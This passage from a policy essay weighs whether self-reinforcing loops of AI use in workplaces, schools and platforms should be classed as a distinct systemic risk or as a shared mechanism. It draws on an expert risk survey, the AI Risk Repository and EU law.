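Loop gain helps to explain how such combinations can become dangerous. Suppose AI use in workplaces and AI use in schools each reinforce themselves with a gain of 0.6, meaning that each extra unit of use causes another 0.6 units. Separately, either would level off at 2.5 times the first change. Now suppose each extra unit in workplaces also causes half a unit in schools, because schools prepare pupils for those jobs, and each extra unit in schools causes half a unit in workplaces, because graduates expect to work with AI. The combined gain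 is then 0.6 plus 0.5, or 1.1, so total use keeps growing.

A government that studied either field while treating the other as fixed would conclude that the change would settle. This would be a systemic risk in the strict sense, because the danger comes from the connection between two processes that are stable by themselves. The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured such connections for AI. But if they exist, separate assessments of hiring, education and social media could all be correct and still miss the overall effect.

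Both philosophers' models give reason not to treat the loop as a wholly separate risk. In each, the loop would be one of several causes, and stopping it would reduce the danger without removing the others.

### How official and expert schemes classify it

The AI Risk Repository, a database that Slattery and colleagues compiled from 74 earlier frameworks, sorts most of its 1,725 documented risks into 24 categories. Category 5.2, "Loss of human agency and autonomy", covers people delegating key decisions to AI and AI systems making decisions that reduce human control. As a result, people may feel disempowered, become less able to shape a fulfilling life or lose cognitive abilities. This category describes the outcome in premise 4 but does not require a loop. Overreliance, filter bubbles, the devaluation of human effort and the centralisation of power have their own categories.

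*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how 272 experts rated these categories in three rounds in late 2025. After each round, the experts saw the group's anonymous answers and reasons and could revise their own. They estimated severity only for risks they knew about, and 127 claimed expertise in category 5.2. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy.

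The experts did not rate category 5.2 among the five most severe risks, and it was not among the five they most often chose as a top concern. They also estimated the chance of catastrophe by 2030, assuming governments and organisations made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The average estimate was at least 5 percent for every category and above 10 percent for five others, so the average for 5.2 was between 5 and 10 percent.

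That is a high probability for a catastrophe, but Saeri and colleagues warn that experts on a subject often give higher probabilities for extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. People who volunteer for such a study may also be unusually worried. But the method could understate slow losses of agency, because it covered only the next five years and its severity scale had no separate measure for lost skills or options. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the scale may suit security threats better than gradual social change. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that loss of agency matters less than the risks above it.

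The experts' written comments suggest that they did not all have the same risk in mind. On category 5.2, one expert cited gradual disempowerment as a reason to think a catastrophe was possible, while another worried about suicides among people who rely on chatbots for emotional support. One expert came closest to premise 2 in writing that overreliance "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing". Another described self-reinforcing dynamics in the centralisation of power. Saeri and colleagues selected these comments, so we can't tell from them how common each view was, but experts did describe similar feedback in different categories.

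The EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" more narrowly than premise 6 does. It applies the term to risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models, could significantly affect the EU market or society, and can spread at scale. But a loop can arise from ordinary models and the people who use them. A video recommender is not normally a general-purpose model, and the Act regulates hiring software under a separate "high-risk" category. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large platforms to assess systemic risks from their services, including their recommenders. European law therefore covers parts of several loops, but under different rules for different products.

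The 2026 International AI Safety Report comes closer because it treats risks to human autonomy as systemic. It covers people's ability to make informed choices and act on them, and discusses AI companions, weaker critical thinking and excessive trust in AI output. But its category, like category 5.2, does not require a loop.

### A separate category or a shared mechanism

A separate category would give someone responsibility for the problem. If employment regulators look only at jobs and education ministries only at schools, nobody may be watching how AI use in one field increases it in the other. A category would also encourage researchers to collect data on loops and ask experts to rate them directly. Alignment work can't be relied on to prevent these losses of human agency, because some would remain even if every AI system were aligned.

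The argument for treating optimisation loops as a mechanism shared by several risks, rather than as a separate risk, is that they produce different harms through different forces. In hiring, they may make applications less informative, while on a video platform they may shift users' preferences. High blood pressure similarly contributes to strokes, heart attacks and kidney disease, so doctors measure and treat it without counting it as an additional kind of stroke. Researchers could likewise study loop gain wherever it occurs and record the resulting harm under employment, misinformation or loss of agency.

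The third test also supports this view, because many remedies for loops also help with other risks. Practising without AI helps workers during a system failure, and limits on manipulation protect users even when there is no feedback. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the expert study's website, suggests competition policy and labour protections for risks that safeguards on AI models cannot fix. These could reduce the pressure on the architects and the teacher, but governments already have other reasons to adopt them.

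Although the remedies mostly overlap, loops need their own kind of monitoring, because a developer who tests a model before release cannot see how the next model will respond to people's changed behaviour.

Premise 6 is therefore more convincing as a claim about a distinct mechanism than as a claim about a separate category of harm. A regulator that already checks hiring software for discrimination could repeat the check each year on new applications to see whether applicants' adaptations had changed who was selected. If these loops were treated as a separate category of risk, a different regulator might do this for hiring, feeds and chatbots together. It would be more likely to notice connections between them, but might also count the same harm twice, for instance by recording a translator's lost work under both unemployment and loss of agency.

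Treating loops as a shared mechanism also risks what Saeri and colleagues call an "accountability sink", in which responsibility shared by many organisations ends up belonging to none of them. Each regulator might assume that another was measuring the loop. A government could avoid this by leaving enforcement with the existing regulators and having one public body collect their results and estimate how strongly the loops affect each other.
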